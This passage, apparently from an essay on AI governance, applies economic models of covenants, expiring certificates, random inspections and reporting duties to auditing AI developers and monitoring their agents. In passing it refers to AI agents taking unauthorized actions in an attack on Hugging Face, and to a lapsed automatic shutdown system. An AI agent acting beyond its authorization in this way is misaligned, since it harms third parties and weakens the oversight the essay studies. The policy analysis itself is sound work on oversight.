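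METR has proposed a similar trigger for AI. It wants developers to log incidents in which their agents misbehave, and ideally to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Auditors would then focus on cases that already showed signs of trouble.

However, Townsend's borrower has to pay 110 to avoid a check, while a developer can report no incidents without paying anything. Auditors therefore need to check some clean reports too. If reporting an incident costs a developer $10 million and the penalty for a false clean report is $50 million, they need to check just over one clean report in five to make honesty worthwhile, assuming that a check always finds the incident.

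Loan covenants give lenders another way to respond before a borrower defaults. A typical covenant limits a firm's debt to a set multiple of its yearly earnings. Lenders test some covenants every quarter, and others only when the firm takes a specified action, such as borrowing more. After a breach, the lender can usually demand early repayment, though it often agrees to continue the loan on stricter terms. The lender can act while the firm still has money, without having to show that the firm was bad from the start.

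An AI developer could promise an insurer or regulator that it will keep an automatic shutdown system working, notify its auditor before a major training run, and repeat safety tests whenever it changes a filter. Had OpenAI made these promises, it would have breached the first on September 20, whether or not anyone was harmed. The regulator could then have sent in an auditor or required a larger bond until OpenAI repaired the system.

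Covenants work best when both sides can measure compliance. Accountants have detailed rules for calculating earnings, but nobody has agreed on how to measure whether a company monitors its agents adequately. It may be easier to write a covenant about information, such as a promise to send the auditor every security alert of a certain kind. Under that covenant, the auditor would have seen the June alert almost two weeks before the attack began. On-call staff had judged that alert too minor to justify stopping the test.

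### Audits that expire

Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings should state the assumptions they depend on and expire when those assumptions no longer hold. Auditors would periodically examine slow-changing matters such as safety culture, review major changes and serious incidents as they happen, and monitor fast-changing systems automatically.

An expiry date is the simplest version. At the rates in the earlier example, a certificate meant to guarantee at least a 90% chance of soundness would have to expire after about 39 days. If the company changed twice as fast, the certificate would have to expire in less than three weeks.

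Certificates can have later expiry dates if they also lapse after certain events. Suppose four fifths of failures come from major model updates, and the certificate lapses whenever the developer reports one. Suppose also that sound and unsound developers update equally often. If three months pass without an update, the chance that the developer is still sound is 96%, compared with 83% for a reader who knows only the date of the audit.

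That advantage depends on honest reporting. If the developer reports only half of its updates, the chance falls to 89%. Signed records of which model is running, like those in an attestable audit, could reveal an unreported update. Reports from outsiders would help reveal incidents, since Hugging Face announced the July break-in three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents.

### Random and scheduled inspections

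If a developer knows when the next audit will be, it can relax after one and prepare for the next. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models this problem with a firm that cares about its reputation and whose quality changes over time, depending partly on its effort. An inspector decides when to pay for a check that reveals the firm's quality.

They found that scheduled inspections are better when the inspector mainly wants information, because a check soon after the last one would reveal little new. Random inspections are better when the inspector mainly wants the firm to keep making an effort. The best plan can combine the two.

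The earlier example shows why random timing helps. Suppose one auditor inspects every six months and another inspects at random times, averaging once every six months. The table shows the chance that the next inspection will find a developer unsound if it has just become so.

| When the developer becomes unsound | Scheduled inspections | Random inspections |
|---|---|---|
| One month after the last inspection | 35% | 47% |
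| Five months after the last inspection | 75% | 47% |

With scheduled inspections, a developer that lets its safeguards slip after one month will probably have restored them before anyone looks. Random inspections make the risk of discovery the same every day, so the developer has as much reason to be careful just after an inspection as at any other time.

But random inspections sometimes leave long gaps. At this frequency, a developer has a 14% chance of going a whole year without one, and by then the public would know almost nothing about its condition. A regulator could avoid this by requiring one scheduled audit a year and adding surprise checks in between.

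Surprise checks also require an auditor who doesn't need an invitation. METR's researchers came to OpenAI in August at the company's invitation and studied dates it had chosen. Embedded assessors could pick a few days at random each month and ask for the complete logs, if their contracts allowed it.

### Reputation after a breakdown

*Reputation for Quality* (2013), by Simon Board and Moritz Meyer-ter-Vehn, models a firm whose quality changes over time, depending on its past investment. Customers see neither the quality nor the investment, and learn about quality from occasional news. The firm's incentive to invest depends on the kind of news customers get.

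If customers receive news only when a breakthrough proves that quality is high, a firm with a poor reputation has the most to gain from investing, and one with an excellent reputation has little reason to invest. If the only news is of breakdowns that prove quality is low, a firm with an excellent reputation invests to protect it, while one with a poor reputation may stop investing.

Outsiders hear about AI safety mostly through breakdowns, such as the attack on Hugging Face. The model is therefore a reason to worry about what a developer does after a scandal, when it may have little reputation left to protect. A demanding audit could help by letting the developer prove that it has improved.

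Real incidents are less conclusive than the breakdowns in this version of the model. A developer that reports 80 incidents may be more careless than one that reports two, or it may monitor its agents more closely. Customers who compare only the totals could punish a developer for closer monitoring.

### When a duty to report discourages looking

The same problem arises if the law makes developers report every serious flaw they find. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a developer's systems have a hidden flaw. If the developer does nothing, outsiders will discover an existing flaw one time in four and the developer will lose $100 million, so its expected loss is $5 million. A search costs $1 million and always finds the flaw if there is one, and the developer can then fix it cheaply. Without a duty to report, the developer searches, because the search costs less than the expected loss.

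Now suppose the developer must report any flaw it finds, and each report costs it $30 million in lawsuits and lost sales. Searching now costs an average of $7 million, which is $1 million for the search plus a 20% chance of losing $30 million. The developer does better by not searching, so any flaw remains, even though the duty to report was supposed to give the public more information.

California's suit could lead other developers to conclude that keeping fewer records is safer. Bonta describes the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 known incidents, but according to IBTimes UK, OpenAI itself reported these cases to his office. So far there is no clear sign that OpenAI has drawn this conclusion. It has continued a broad review of its agents' activity and told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized actions. However, it had little prospect of keeping the July attack secret, because Hugging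 Face was already investigating.

A regulator could reduce the cost of reporting. In the example, the developer searches again if a report costs it less than $20 million, so lower penalties for prompt reports, like those suggested for stolen weights, could help. But victims might object if this also reduced their compensation, and the regulator has little control over lost sales.

The regulator could instead require developers to search. If auditors always noticed when a developer had skipped a search, a penalty slightly over $2 million would be enough, because searching costs the developer $2 million more than not searching. Auditors can check whether a search took place much more easily than whether a company has a flaw that nobody has found. A developer could still comply by running a weak search, so the auditor should design part of the search and decide which systems it covers.
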